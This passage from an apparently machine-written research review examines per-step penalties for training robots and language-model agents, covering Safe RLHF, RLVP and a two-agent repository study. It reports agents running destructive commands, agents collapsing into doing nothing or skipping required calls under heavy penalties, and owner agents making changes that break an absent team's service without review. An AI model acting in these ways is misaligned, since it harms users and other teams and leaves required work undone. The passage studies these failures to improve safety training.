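| Difference reward | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| RECON, trained on alternatives too | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

A drop of three quarters is large compared with the spread. But the robots incurred a penalty when either of them was on a marked spot, as well as when both were. Much of the harm therefore depended on the position of one robot alone, and an ordinary penalty for each robot might have captured it. The simulations have a similar weakness. Their penalty grows with $\log(\alpha N + 1)$, where $N$ is the number of robots involved. With $\alpha = 1$, this term is 0.69 for one robot and 1.10 for two, so a single robot causes most of the harm that a pair does.

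Rustagi and Saisubramanian justify the logarithm on the grounds that people hardly notice whether ten robots or eleven block a corridor, but they don't explain why the penalty should depend only on the present joint state. A penalty of this kind makes ten minutes of blockage exactly ten times as bad as one, and people waiting to get through might not judge the delay that way.

### From whole responses to single commands

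*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models by learning a cost for the model's whole response and using a Lagrange multiplier to keep that cost down while the model learned to be helpful. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, each episode ends after one step, and the cost is Markovian whatever the response contains. But a single cost for the response doesn't identify which sentence was harmful, and this matters more when the model is an agent that issues dozens of commands.

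*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) checks each of the agent's actions against a fixed set of rules, using the state just before the action. Each violation, such as destructively deleting files or making a phone call before a required check, incurs a penalty of $-\lambda$. This penalty is a cost $c(s,a)$ in the original sense. The agent also earns its usual reward for completing the task and a small credit of $+\beta$ for actions that satisfy a rule.

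They argue that such rules suit these agents because software can recognise a forbidden command much more reliably than it can recognise progress. A second argument comes from the way language models now learn. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the group. If all four attempts in a group fail, they all have a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing. If one of them also ran a destructive command, at a penalty of 1, the scores are −1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is −0.25. The destructive attempt is now 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it. In general, for an outcome reward $O$ and path signals $\Phi$ with weight $\beta$,

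$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Phi),$$

and when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, only the middle term remains. (RLVP itself normalises the two signals separately and attaches the penalty to the words of the offending command.)

On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks at a real command line, Li and Shi trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, five times with each method:

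| | Outcome reward only | With path penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The drop in violations is far larger than the spread between runs, and the agent didn't achieve it by doing less. The evidence that the penalty doesn't reduce task success is weaker. The difference of 2.5 points is well within the noise, but it equals a fifth of the tasks the agent could solve, and five runs can't rule out a loss of that size. On simpler tasks in system administration and customer service, where the models succeed often, the full method removed nearly all violations while success stayed high.

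Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls. The paper's motivating examples are such calls, but none of its experiments involves a live one. A coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the text under the authors' direction, which is a reason to want an independent rerun.

Many of the rules depend on earlier events. For example, an agent should not repeat a request that someone has just refused, and it should read a file before overwriting it. A check on the current state and action can enforce these rules only if the state includes a record of past refusals and reads, like the counter that made repeated splashing Markovian. Li and Shi use this kind of check without discussing the choice. It is safer here than on the driving grid, because software can log every command and the designer already knows what to log. They do give evidence for penalizing the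 responsible action instead of the whole run. On a chain of file operations, adding the same signals to the run's total reward doubled the number of episodes the agent needed.

### Why a penalty alone taught the agent to do nothing

To isolate the penalty's effect, Li and Shi trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model received a penalty for each step that produced an error and no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Li and Shi call this problem the inaction trap, because a model can most reliably avoid errors by attempting nothing.

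An outcome reward can offset per-step penalties only if it is large enough and the agent sometimes earns it. Suppose a proof attempt takes ten steps, each with a 30% chance of an error, and each error carries a penalty of 1. The average penalty is then 3 for an attempt and 0 for a blank page. If 20% of attempts succeed, trying is worthwhile only if the reward for a finished proof exceeds 15. If only 1% succeed at the start of training, the reward must exceed 300. When every attempt in a group fails, the model learns only from the penalties.

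This is why the full method includes credits and a few scripted demonstrations of good behaviour. In the Lean experiment, none of the runs with a credit and no penalty collapsed, but when Li and Shi combined the penalty with a credit for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed and the third reached full success. A credit also can't reward something the agent never tries. In a task where the agent had to read an access file before it could write to a protected one, every method without demonstrations failed, and one demonstration was enough for complete success.

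The choice of what to penalise partly explains the Lean result. An error in Lean harms nobody, and most people find a proof by trying steps that fail. The same thing happened in a simulated airline service desk, where general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the calls its task required. Rules drawn from the airline's policy avoided the collapse, but on average the agent did no better than with the outcome reward alone.

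In a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced the rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken them. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported had not occurred. Agents trained on the rules averaged 0.38 violations per episode, while those trained on the judge averaged 0.94 and never completed a task. Li and Shi blame the false reports. The rule-trained agents had mixed results, with an average success of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what three runs produce if one succeeds completely and two fail. The experiment is still a reason for caution about penalties learned from feedback, which will rarely be more accurate than this judge.

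### A penalty for harmful favours

A penalty can also change a language-model agent's behaviour without any training. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two agents with separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needs a change to a file that the other owns. It should ask a reviewer, but the reviewer doesn't respond, so the owner often makes the change as a favour. The obvious change always breaks an absent team's service, although a safe alternative exists.

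Both agents run on GPT-6-Luna, and their instructions promise 10 points for every test their own work passes. In the penalty condition, the instructions add that everyone loses 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that fails, and the agents see a running record of their losses. Each condition has 200 tasks:

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a favour | 77.5% | 70.5% |
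| Favours that did harm | 43.9% | 24.1% |
| Requesting agent completed its task | 77.5% | 70.5% |
| Owner completed its task | 99.0% | 98.5% |

The percentages have different bases, so the counts are easier to compare. Without the penalty, the owners did 155 favours, 68 of them harmful. With it, they did 141, 34 of them harmful. Harmful favours fell by half and safe ones rose from 87 to 107, so the owners mostly found safer ways to help. In one task, a shared function padded codes to eight characters. Without the penalty, the owner changed it to pad everyone's codes to ten. With the penalty, the owner added an optional width and left eight as the default.

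Agents completed 14 fewer requests with the penalty. Some of the lost help would have been harmless. In one case, an owner made a safe change without the penalty, but with it only said that it had no objection, and the request was not completed. If the tasks were independent, the fall in the share of harmful favours would be nearly four times its standard error, and the fall in completed requests only about one and a half times. The evidence for the first effect is therefore much stronger, although each group of ten tasks shares a history, which makes both effects less certain.

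This is a per-step penalty only in a loose sense. The tests run once after each task, on the repository's final state, and both agents lose the same number of points regardless of which one made the change. The repository resets between tasks, so damage cannot build up across them. Choudhury and colleagues neither state nor defend a Markov assumption, but their set-up satisfies one if a whole task counts as a single action. RECON would divide the loss between the agents, for instance by deducting more points from an owner who could have chosen the safe change than from the agent who asked for it.
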